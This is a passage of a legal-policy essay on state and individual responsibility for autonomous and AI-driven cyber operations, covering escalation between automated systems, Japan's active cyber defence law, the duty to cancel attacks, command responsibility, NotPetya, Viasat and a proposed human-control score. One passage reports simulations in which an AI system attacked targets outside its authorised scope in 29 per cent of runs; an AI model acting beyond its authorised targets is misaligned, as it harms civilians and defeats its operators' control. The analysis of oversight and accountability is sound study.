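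| B corrupts A's system, which then fires on a cruise ship and a naval centre belonging to C | A is responsible to C, unless it can plead force majeure | It depends on whether A should have prevented or discovered the tampering | A probably is, unless its security was excellent and the tampering unforeseeable |
| A's and B's submarines provoke each other until B's sink A's | B is responsible, unless it was really under armed attack | Both probably acted unreasonably | Both fall short more clearly |

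In the second scenario, B may also be responsible to C if it could foresee that its tampering would make A's submarines fire.

Under the reasonableness standard, a state would at least have to train its system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions, review it as a weapon and protect it from tampering. The abundance-of-caution standard would also require the state to have very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against an opposing automated system before deployment. The proposal leaves open whether reasonableness already requires these additional checks. Under either standard, the state that deployed the system would have to show that it had been careful, which is sensible because it holds the test records.

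The demand for very high confidence is hard to meet. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misreads fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters as attacks, engineers need about 30,000 tests without an error. The tests must also resemble real encounters, and an adversary will try to create situations that the tests didn't cover. Still, a state that has to run such tests will find many faults before they can kill anyone.

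### Can machines start a conflict by themselves?

In the third scenario, A's submarines approach B's submarines just outside A's territorial waters and use sonar to study them. B's submarines respond by jamming the sonar. A's submarines treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's submarines treat the shots as an attack and sink A's submarines. Each system behaves as its makers trained it to, and no person chooses the outcome. A decade ago, the two governments might have pleaded force majeure. With more such vessels at sea, it is now hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the encounter.

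In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly warn of "flash wars" that move too fast for human oversight, but acknowledge that AI systems currently cannot wage fully autonomous cyber warfare against each other. No publicly known armed conflict has begun this way, so the evidence comes from other fields.

The best evidence of how automated systems interact comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators found that trading programs had been rapidly buying and selling the same futures contracts among themselves. An automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and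 the other set its at 1.2706 times the first's, so prices rose by about 27 per cent in each round.

The booksellers' error can be written as a general formula for two systems that answer each other:

size of the exchange after *n* rounds = initial size × (*a* × *b*)^*n*

If one side answers each move with *a* times its strength and the other with *b* times, the exchange grows by a factor of *a* × *b* each round. When both ratios are 1.2, it grows by 44 per cent a round and is 38 times its initial size after ten rounds, which take one minute at six seconds each. If *a* × *b* is below 1, the exchange dies out. Real systems won't keep to fixed ratios, but the formula shows why responses that look moderate one at a time can still escalate.

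A market also has an exchange that can pause trading for everyone, but nobody controls both sides of a conflict between states. Each state would have to limit its own system, for instance by letting it respond once and then wait for a person. This would break the loop even if only one state did it.

The warning is therefore plausible for a fast exchange of disruption between networks, but less so for war, because a person still has to decide to use armed force unless a government has delegated that decision too. The more realistic danger is that leaders discover serious damage, don't know whose system started it, and feel they have to respond before they find out.

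### Margulies on speed and proportionality

Margulies accepts that software can be biased, can fail when its inputs change slightly, and can be hard to explain. He would still let states use it to strike back outside armed conflict if they take precautions. Because the response itself may have to be instant, he would have states take some precautions before it and others after it.

He begins by loosening the test of proportionality. In the 1978 *Air Service* arbitration, France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States threatened to block Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal held that this threat was not clearly disproportionate, though it went further than the French restriction, and said that proportionality can at best be judged by approximation. From this Margulies derives a "margin of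 appreciation", a measure of deference to the victim. A response may go somewhat beyond the original injury, but the victim earns that margin by taking precautions where they are feasible:

- *Reconnaissance:* the state maps a likely adversary's networks before any attack, so that its software can identify the attacker and avoid unrelated systems.
- *Coordination:* several different programs check one another, so that one program's error does not decide the response.
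- *Repairs:* the state helps to mend any damage to bystanders, for example by supplying a software patch.
- *Review:* independent experts examine how the software performed and correct it.

Margulies says a binding duty to take these precautions would be new law, but that existing law already allows a state to cite them as evidence that its response was proportionate. He considers repairs the least practical of the four, since a state may not want to share patches with a rival.

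He also answers the objection that coordination takes time, arguing that programs can check one another very quickly and that any delay will shrink as computers improve. That is convincing about computing speed, but a dozen programs that share the same poor evidence can all identify the wrong culprit within a second.

A more serious objection is to the reconnaissance that Margulies would require wherever feasible, even when it involves planting software in a foreign government's network in peacetime. In his example, that software recognises an attack from inside the attacker's network and strikes back at once. He regards such spying as lawful, and even useful to everyone because it makes responses more accurate. But a government that found the software could not know that it was there only to retaliate. On the view that any unauthorised access breaches sovereignty, planting it would also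 be a wrongful act and would give the other state grounds for countermeasures.

His margin could also feed the loop described above. Only the victim is entitled to it, but two automated systems may each classify the other as the aggressor. If each then inflicts slightly more injury than it suffered, *a* and *b* are both above 1. A fixed cap on the number of automated responses would solve this better than further argument about proportionality.

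### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has chosen a slower approach that keeps people in charge. Its parliament passed a law on "active cyber defence" in May 2025. Since 1 October 2026, the police and the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, have had the power to enter hostile servers and neutralise them before they cause damage (The Straits Times, *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*). They may act once they detect signs of an impending serious attack, and may delete harmful programs from a suspected attacker's server (Adnkronos, *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct*, 2026).

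In Japan, several people have to agree before the government acts against an attacking server. When the government receives a warning, for instance from a power company, officials discuss whether to act, at the National Security Council if necessary. An independent commission headed by Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, then gives final permission. If the server appears to be abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister. The police deal with most attacks, and the military joins them in cases serious enough to affect national security, according to Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始＝警察・自衛隊が「無害化」*.

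How long this takes in practice is unclear, but a process that involves ministers and an outside commission will rarely finish within minutes. In an emergency the law lets officers act without the commission's prior approval and notify it afterwards. This saves time, but it means that urgent operations start without an independent check.

Even the emergency procedure would probably not have saved the substations in the invented case. The law is more useful against an attack that takes days or weeks to prepare, when a server is already collecting infected machines but has not yet used them. This requires noticing the preparations. *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, predicts that the main constraint will be connecting scattered warning signs quickly enough. The government's new powers to collect and analyse communications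 data don't take effect until 23 November 2027.

Those powers are also the most contested part of the law, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* reports questions about how to stop the government from overusing them. The neutralisation power may worry other governments more. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) reports that an unnamed senior official compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases.

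The commission's permission makes an operation lawful in Japan, but without the consent of the state where the server is, Japan would still need a justification under international law. Stroppa lists Japan among the states that accept both countermeasures and necessity in cyberspace. Necessity would suit the Japanese law better than countermeasures, since officers may have to act before they know who controls a server. But the law lets them act on signs of an attack, and signs alone may not establish the grave and imminent peril that Article 25 requires.

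The system has operated since 1 October, but it is unclear whether officers have disabled a foreign server yet. In late October the government said it wanted to disable the computers the attacks were coming from (Ziegler, *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*, 2026). On 6 November it announced an emergency package after intruders had broken into dozens of companies and government agencies (SecurityWeek, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). Those intrusions are weak evidence that the new power is ineffective, because it was only weeks old and officials may prefer to use it in secret.

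## What must commanders do in war, and can they be blamed if there was no time to act?

If two states go to war, the law of armed conflict governs how they fight, whichever of them struck first. Its main rules on sparing civilians are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India and Iran have not joined it, but most governments accept the core of its Article 57 as customary law. Under that article, armed forces must:

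- take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations
- do everything feasible to check that a target is military
- choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, as far as feasible
- refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive

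"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account.

Suppose the earlier case of the stray system happens during a war between A and B. A aimed the system at B's military supply server, and the hospital is also in B. As before, the alarm sounds at 02:06, the system deletes the hospital's records at 02:20, and the unit halts it at 02:58. Whether A broke the duty to cancel depends on whether this was an "attack" and whether anyone could have cancelled it.

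### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The duty of constant care covers every military operation, but the other duties apply only to attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Most lawyers judge violence by its effects, so using a computer to open a dam's gates and flood a town is an attack. ICC Forum's *Cyber-Attacks as International Crimes under the Rome Statute* also favors judging by effects rather than by the means used.

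Under Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. In its *Comments on the OTP ICC's Draft Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) to count serious illness and severe mental suffering as injury, as the Manual's experts do.

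States disagree most about systems that stop working without physical damage:

| View | Who holds it | Is it an attack to wipe the supply server's software? |
|---|---|---|
| There must be physical damage | Israel | No |
| Loss of function is enough if someone has to replace physical parts | Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts | No, if technicians can reinstall the software |
| Loss of function is enough, even if temporary | France | Yes |

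Under the Israeli view, a force could switch off a civilian payment network for a week without having to check whether it was a military target, whereas under the French view even an hour's disruption of a minor website is an attack, and all the duties apply. The French view protects civilians better, but states that want to disrupt an enemy's networks easily have a reason to resist it.

Deleting the hospital's records could be unlawful even if it was not an attack, because warring parties must respect and protect medical services at all times, and the Tallinn Manual extends this protection to medical data.

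### Cancelling an attack that is already over

The duty to cancel begins when a problem "becomes apparent". In A's case, the officers had 14 minutes after the alarm and needed 52. Investigators have considered much shorter times. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train arrived while the first bomb was in flight. The aircraft then struck again with the train on the bridge. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia estimated that the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react before the first bomb hit. The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not open an investigation.

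When software acts faster than its operators, one option is to judge the attack at launch. Nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell, and the law has never banned either for that reason. Under this approach, an attack is lawful if the commander checked the target properly and limited what the software could do, even if nobody could stop it after launch.

The comparison with a shell is convincing for an operation that lasts seconds but much weaker for software that runs for weeks, because the facts checked at launch go out of date. Suppose that 2 per cent of the servers on a target list change hands each day. After an hour, the list would be wrong about fewer than one server in a thousand. After 30 days, it would be wrong about 45 per cent. If commanders were judged only on the launch, the duty to cancel would have the least effect in long operations, where it is most needed.

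Some lawyers therefore argue that a commander must normally supervise the software and be able to interrupt it. They rely on the duty of constant care, which the Tallinn Manual interprets as requiring awareness of the situation throughout an operation. They would allow unsupervised software only in narrow conditions, such as an attack on a military network that has no connection to civilian ones and is unlikely to change. But a supervisor who needs 52 minutes to stop a 14-minute problem would satisfy this rule and still protect nobody. The rule would also make it almost impossible to use software that defends a network against an attack lasting seconds.

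Governments can answer both arguments by saying that the duty covers only what is feasible. The clause on cancelling doesn't contain the word "feasible", but the International Committee of the Red Cross includes it in its statement of the customary rule. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. The officers on duty in A's control room would not have broken the rule if they could not have acted sooner.

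Their commanders could still have done so, because what was feasible at 02:06 depended on what they had chosen beforehand. If A could have used a system that stopped within one minute of a command, or let the duty officer halt it without asking permission, and the attack would have worked just as well, the commanders failed to take a feasible precaution. Otherwise a state could avoid the duty to cancel by buying weapons that it cannot stop. On this reading, A could lawfully release software that nobody can interrupt, but only if no interruptible system would work and the likely civilian harm was acceptable.

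States have dealt with the same problem with mines. The 1907 convention on automatic contact mines bans unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. A 1996 agreement requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Neither treaty covers software, but both show that states can agree on time limits for weapons that act when nobody is present.

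### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty also binds states outside the treaty. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A cyber tool needs a review if the state intends to use it for attacks, so the disagreement about what counts as an attack also affects which tools need review.

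In Liivoja and Väljataga's book, Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland set out how to review a cyber tool. Reviewers first examine how it works, including its code, its safeguards and how far it acts without an operator. They then establish its normal or expected use and check whether that use is lawful, but they don't have to foresee every misuse.

Software is easier to change than a rifle, and if an update alters what a weapon does, the state must review it again. A system that learns while it is in use may change without an update, so it may no longer behave as it did when reviewers approved it. They could require the system to stop learning after approval, though that would make it less useful.

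A review is also the best occasion to measure how long the system takes to obey a stop command. If it takes 20 minutes, the reviewers could limit its approval to isolated military networks. No state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool, according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026). States rarely publish weapons reviews, so some may have reviewed such tools without saying so, but outsiders can't check whether reviewers consider speed.

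### Intent and knowledge in war crimes

A state can be responsible for breaching these rules even if nobody has committed a crime. To convict a person of attacking civilians, the ICC must find intent and knowledge. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, applies this standard to people who use such software. A soldier who releases it intending to hit civilians and knowing that it will can be guilty, while one who has no reason to doubt the software is not. The difficult case is the soldier who has doubts and releases it anyway, because recklessness falls short of the court's usual standard. The same difficulty arises when an officer orders a strike recommended by software that the officer has reason to distrust.

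A 2015 strike on a hospital shows how much depends on intent. On 3 October an American aircraft fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, because its crew mistook it for a Taliban-held building. Twelve minutes after the firing began, the charity reached an American officer by telephone. Headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, by which time the aircraft had stopped firing. Forty-two people died. The US military disciplined 16 people but said the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

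Jain thinks the gap is smaller in practice than in theory, because courts infer intent from what people do. After a shell hit the Markale market in Sarajevo on 5 February 1994, the Yugoslavia tribunal looked at where the shell had come from and whether there were military targets nearby. Because there were none, the judges concluded that the attackers had targeted civilians intentionally or recklessly. The tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for this crime, so its approach covers more cases than the ICC's.

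Such an inference can be drawn only if there is no other reasonable explanation, and with autonomous software there usually is one, a malfunction. It would be more convincing against a commander who released the same system again after it had hit hospitals all five previous times.

Prosecutors also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who released the software. Jain notes that courts apply this standard less strictly than people assume, citing research in which juries often convicted when they thought guilt only 50 to 75 per cent likely. He doesn't recommend lowering the standard. The research is better evidence that criminal trials are flawed than that prosecutions of cyber operators would be sound. Where guilt can't be proved, he suggests relying on the responsibility of the warring party, which doesn't require finding an individual guilty.

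### Command responsibility

A superior can also be guilty of failing to control subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, but failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

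These conditions are hard to apply when authorisation and harm are far apart. Suppose a general in A authorised the system in March and the unit released it one night in June. No crime was about to happen in March, and at 02:20 that night the general was asleep and nobody had told her that anything was wrong. Malik and colleagues argue that a system acting at machine speed may produce no information that could warn a commander before the harm occurs.

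Malik and colleagues find little help in the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2004 appeal judgment in *Blaškić*. The judges refused to convict superiors for negligence alone and required that information putting them on notice had been available to them. Malik and colleagues also quote the judges' remark that knowing of just any risk, however low, is not enough. But that remark was about ordering a crime, for which the judges required awareness of a substantial likelihood that carrying out the order would lead to a crime.

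This suggests another route to a conviction. If a general read test results showing that a system attacked targets outside its scope in 29 per cent of runs, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations, and then ordered its release, the general could hardly deny knowing of a substantial likelihood that it would do so again. The resulting attack might not be a crime, however, and the ICC's stricter rule on intent would still protect many reckless commanders.

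Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) describe a related difficulty in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, though they are writing about when civilian hackers lose their protection from attack, not about commanders' guilt. Someone who lays a mine directly causes the harm it does later, because that person fixed the decisive choices in advance, whereas someone who gives an AI agent only a broad goal leaves the agent to make those choices afterwards. They also found that existing technical rules for AI don't require a record of how much the human had decided at launch. Such a record would help a prosecutor show whether the general had approved one named server or "the enemy's logistics".

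Some lawyers hope that command responsibility can fill the gap, an idea that *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) examines at length. The most serious objection is that software is not a subordinate. Article 28 of the Rome Statute concerns crimes by a commander's forces, and under the Statute only human beings can commit crimes. A comment on ICC Forum identifies the same difficulty. If an officer in the unit knowingly sent the system into the hospital, that officer committed a crime, and a general who ignored the warning signs may be responsible for that crime. If every officer believed that the system would stay on its target, there may be no crime for the general to have prevented. Calling the software part of the general's forces doesn't solve this, because the software still has no criminal intent.

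In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They said that commanders must take reasonable measures, but not every conceivable one. A general with 14 minutes and no stop command would therefore have a good defence for those 14 minutes. The duty to punish continues after that. A general who learns at 03:00 that an officer deliberately chose the hospital can no longer save the records but can still report the officer for prosecution.

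If the intrusion was an accident, even a careless one, probably nobody in A's unit committed a war crime. A military court could still punish the carelessness under A's own law. Officers could also face charges if they understood the alarm at 02:06 and decided to let the system continue, but prosecutors would have to show that leaving it running amounted to directing an attack.

### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's policy

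The ICC prosecutor's office published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, report that the office intends to pursue these crimes on the same basis as crimes committed by traditional means. The policy creates no new crimes. Ordinary hacking stays outside the court's jurisdiction unless it forms part of a crime such as genocide or a war crime, according to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*.

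The policy seems to raise the question of automation without settling it. A summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) mentions only its recognition that AI can facilitate crimes and the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. In a *Position Paper*, a working group of the court's bar association (ICCBA) had complained that the March 2025 draft didn't deal adequately with intent where an AI system is partly autonomous or opaque, and had asked for guidance on command responsibility.

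Wilmshurst and colleagues treat AI as a tool that developers, programmers, operators or commanders may use to commit crimes. This approach makes clear that programmers, as well as officers, can be guilty, but it is less helpful when the tool does something none of them wanted.

Courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Digital Watch knew of no public ICC case focused on cyber-enabled crimes when it reported on the policy. More than 100 states have set out views on international law in cyberspace, individually or through regional bodies, but only Austria's position mentions international criminal law. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* adds that operators work covertly and evidence may be spread across several countries.

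### Notifying legislatures

If criminal courts can rarely judge these decisions, legislatures might examine them. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) argues that legislatures already struggle to oversee small, secret operations, and that autonomous tools could bring a state close to war before its legislature knows. It recommends that legislatures gain more technical expertise and consider laws that limit how governments develop and use such tools.

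Malik and colleagues propose that, within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure, a government would be required to notify a legislative committee cleared to see secret material. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying and commanding the system and had weighed the expected harm against the military advantage. It would also identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in private and would publish a censored summary. They reason that officials can easily invent a written notice but would find it harder to keep up a false story under repeated questioning. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody has tested it on secret operations.

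Malik and colleagues then compared six countries and found that the committees with the best access to secrets often may not examine a current operation:

| Country | Main obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|
| United States | The intelligence committees hear of covert action, but military cyber operations usually go to other committees |
| United Kingdom | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the operation is over |
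| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | The committee has no right to secret briefings |

They conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could receive such a notice under existing law. The comparison is their own reading of the statutes. When they had three copies of an AI model repeat it, the copies exactly matched only 53 per cent of the original entries, but reached the same total of one.

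They contrast the 48-hour notice that Congress receives of certain raids and strikes against named people with its quarterly briefings on cyber operations. But they omit section 395 of the same title of the US Code, which also requires written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. American law is therefore closer to their proposal than they suggest, although its deadline runs from the operation and the one they propose runs from the authorisation.

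One reform proposal is modelled on Canada, where a minister who blocks the review of a current operation must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Under the proposal, the committee would receive the authorisation record within 72 hours even if the minister postponed the review. If this duty applied only after an internal finding, a government could avoid it by not making the finding, so the proposal would tie the duty to the authorisation itself.

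The notice would not have saved the hospital's records, because seventy-two hours is more than 300 times as long as the 14-minute window, and a committee could not have halted the system anyway. The notice could come before the harm if the government authorised the system months ahead, as with the general in March, but the minister could still postpone any review until the operation was over.

The proposal would do more for accountability afterwards. A dated record, held outside the executive, would show which targets the general had approved and which side effects she had foreseen. Officials who know they will have to list those effects may also consider them more carefully. But the record would stay secret from B and the hospital, and it would not change what prosecutors have to prove.

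The proposal also exempts purely defensive tools, to avoid discouraging states from protecting their networks. A government could try to claim this exemption for software that strikes back at a foreign server within seconds. Its legislature might then hear nothing about the systems that leave people the least time to intervene.

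## Has anyone been made to answer for cross-border cyber damage, and what would change that?

No state has publicly paid another for damage done by a cyber operation, and none has had to defend one before an international court. Governments have named the states they blame, imposed sanctions, and charged officers they can't arrest. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, looked at eleven operations that governments or security companies had traced to states. Investigators had usually identified the culprit fairly well, but almost no compensation or legal consequences followed. Two Russian operations, NotPetya in 2017 and the attack on the satellite company Viasat in 2022, illustrate this pattern.

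### How fast NotPetya moved

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The worm looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Foreign companies with an office in Ukraine often used the same program, and the worm spread abroad through their internal networks.

NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines at the American drug company Merck within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to a New Jersey appeals court. It eventually reached more than 40,000. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that NotPetya brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Staff at the Danish shipping company Maersk took more than two hours to disconnect their global network, and then rebuilt about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

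An infected machine usually restarted itself ten minutes to an hour after infection and did not work afterwards. For many employees, that restart was the first sign of trouble. At Merck, the worm had already infected about half of the machines it would eventually infect before the first one restarted. Switching off a machine in time could sometimes save its disk, but no one could have stopped the spread through the company. The operators couldn't stop the worm either, because it had no built-in way to abort.

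Microsoft found infections in 65 countries. The usual estimate of the damage, 10 billion dollars, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House has not published its method. Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser reported losses totalling about 2.3 billion dollars, so more than three quarters of the total would have to come from other victims. That is possible, because the worm hit a large part of Ukraine's economy. The individual figures are uncertain too. Merck first gave its loss as 870 million dollars and later claimed 1.4 billion from its insurers. The estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, but a court awarding compensation would want each loss proved separately.

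### Who paid for NotPetya

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. The United Kingdom, the United States and several allies did so on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the malware's release. Russia denied it. In its statement, the United Kingdom accused Russia of "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". Three months later, the British Attorney General denied that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. None of these governments publicly asked Russia for compensation.

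The United States cited NotPetya when it imposed sanctions in March 2018 on Russian agencies and individuals, including the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The European Union followed in July 2020 with its first cyber sanctions, which covered the GRU unit it held responsible. In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six GRU officers. None is known to have been arrested. Sanctions and indictments may make life harder for the officers, but they don't compensate victims for the damage.

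Insurers and shareholders bore most of the cost. In June 2018, less than four months after governments had named Russia, the insurer Zurich refused a claim by the food company Mondelez. Zurich cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the public attribution supported its argument. Mondelez sued for 100 million dollars, and they settled in 2022. Merck won its case against its insurers in New Jersey, where the appeals court held in 2023 that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a non-military company's accounting software, whether or not a government was behind it. The remaining insurers, with about 700 million dollars at stake, settled in January 2024.

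Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A victim of another attack like NotPetya may therefore have less insurance and still no practical claim against the state that launched it.

### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, as did households and businesses across Europe. In France, nearly 9,000 customers of one provider lost their connection. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity because they could run automatically.

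The attackers had erased data the modems needed to connect, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. Many owners outside the war therefore had to replace equipment. Under the prevailing view, as Schmitt describes it, that can be enough to violate a state's sovereignty. Germany would have a stronger claim over the turbines than the hypothetical state C has over its hospital's deleted records, but it has not publicly brought one.

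The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and others blamed Russia on 10 May 2022, after 75 days, about a third of the time they had taken to assign blame for NotPetya.

| | NotPetya | Viasat |
|---|---|---|
| Operation took effect | 27 June 2017 | 24 February 2022 |
| Western governments named Russia | After 233 days | After 75 days |
| First sanctions citing the operation | 28 days after that | None announced with the attribution |
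| Criminal charges | October 2020, six officers | None made public |
| Compensation from Russia | None | None |

Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine when governments attributed the Viasat attack to it, so another sanction would have added little. Faster attribution has many uses, such as warning other possible victims, but in this case it brought nobody closer to compensation.

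### Proof and secrecy

A claimant state would have to prove who carried out the operation and how much damage it did. The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya in 2018 published little evidence. The 2020 US indictment described what each officer had allegedly done. No court has tested it, because the officers are in Russia, but it would have given a claimant a good start. The need for proof would probably have delayed a claim over NotPetya but not defeated it.

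Governments often learn who was responsible by spying on the culprit, and keeping that evidence secret makes proof harder. In the 2018 speech that set out the British view of sovereignty, Wright also said that a state has no legal duty to publish the information behind an attribution. A government can issue a press statement or impose a sanction without publishing its evidence, but a court can't fairly rely on evidence that the accused state has had no chance to answer.

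Nayak and colleagues suggest that states could submit intelligence under seal, as prosecutors did at the war crimes tribunals. They also want to exclude claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state can't test. The two proposals are compatible only if the accused state is allowed to see the sealed material, which intelligence agencies want to prevent. Nayak and colleagues leave the standard of evidence to later work, though it may be the hardest part of the problem when nobody admits to the operation.

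### Jurisdiction

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts it generally. A case against Russia would need a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the particular dispute, and no treaty binding on Russia does this for cyber damage in general. The Security Council can't hold Russia to account either, because Russia has a veto.

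National courts normally cannot judge foreign states. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim against Ethiopia by a man in Maryland whose computer had been infected with spyware, because part of the wrongdoing had happened abroad. English law has an exception for personal injury and damage to tangible property caused by acts in the United Kingdom. Under that exception, the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia in January 2026 to pay more than three million pounds to a satirist whose phones had been infected with spyware. This is the closest a state has come to being held financially liable for hacking, but a company that lost only data would struggle to fit the exception, and collecting the money from a foreign government is harder still.

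A body that could handle some claims is being set up for the war in Ukraine. A Register of Damage in The Hague records losses caused by Russia's wrongful acts in Ukraine since 24 February 2022, and a convention signed in December 2025 would create a commission to decide the claims. The NotPetya attack of 2017 is too early to be covered. The Viasat attack happened on the first day the register covers, so Ukrainian users might have a claim, but the disruption to wind turbines in Germany is not covered because it occurred outside Ukraine.

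### Political cost

In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane, a researcher in international law, explains that some obligations, including the basic rules on protecting civilians in war, are owed to all states. Under Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility, any state may complain when another breaks them, so the obstacle is not a shortage of possible claimants. Zigane attributes states' reluctance to restrict AI weapons to military ties, alliances and the arms trade.

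States also have their own cyber operations to consider, because a government that demands payment for a worm's stray effects helps establish a rule that others could use against it. Such a rule would be awkward for the United States, given that Stuxnet infected computers in more than 155 countries. Sanctions avoid this problem because a government can impose them under its own law and choose how severe they are, without having to justify them to a foreign judge. Political drawbacks and problems of jurisdiction explain the lack of claims over NotPetya better than doubt about who did it.

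States sometimes pay when they can avoid admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of Iranians killed when its warship shot down an airliner in 1988. The settlement ended a case that Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice, and the United States did not accept legal responsibility. A state whose software accidentally caused damage abroad might accept a similar arrangement, but it would first have to acknowledge that the software was its own. States that run covert operations have a strong reason not to do so.

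### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues try to shift attention to what a state did before the damage. Several of them also worked on the proposal to notify legislatures of autonomous cyber weapons. They give a system a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions:

- *Understand (U):* whether the state studied how the system behaves before using it
- *Predict (P):* whether it could list the possible targets in advance
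- *Override (O):* whether a designated operator can abort the operation at any moment
- *Time (T):* how long the state has between seeing an action and the action becoming irreversible, with a full mark for hours or more
- *Audit (A):* whether logs survive that a body outside the unit can review

The "meaningful human control" score is then a weighted average:

MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

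The highest-scoring real case is Volt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state that kept hidden access to American infrastructure, in some networks for at least five years. Its scores are 0.70 for U, 0.65 for P, 0.61 for O, and 0.70 for both T and A:

(0.25 × 0.70) + (0.25 × 0.65) + (0.30 × 0.61) + (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.10 × 0.70) = 0.66

NotPetya scores 0.23 and the Viasat attack 0.24. To decide whether a score is good enough, the preprint sets a pass mark that rises with the risk to civilians:

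pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1 ÷ *R*)

π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With π at 0.85 and *R* at 15, the pass mark is 0.875. If the target is certainly civilian, the pass mark rises to 0.98. A hypothetical defensive system with independent review, full logs and a working kill switch scores 0.91, so it meets the first pass mark but not the second. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted an *R* of 15.

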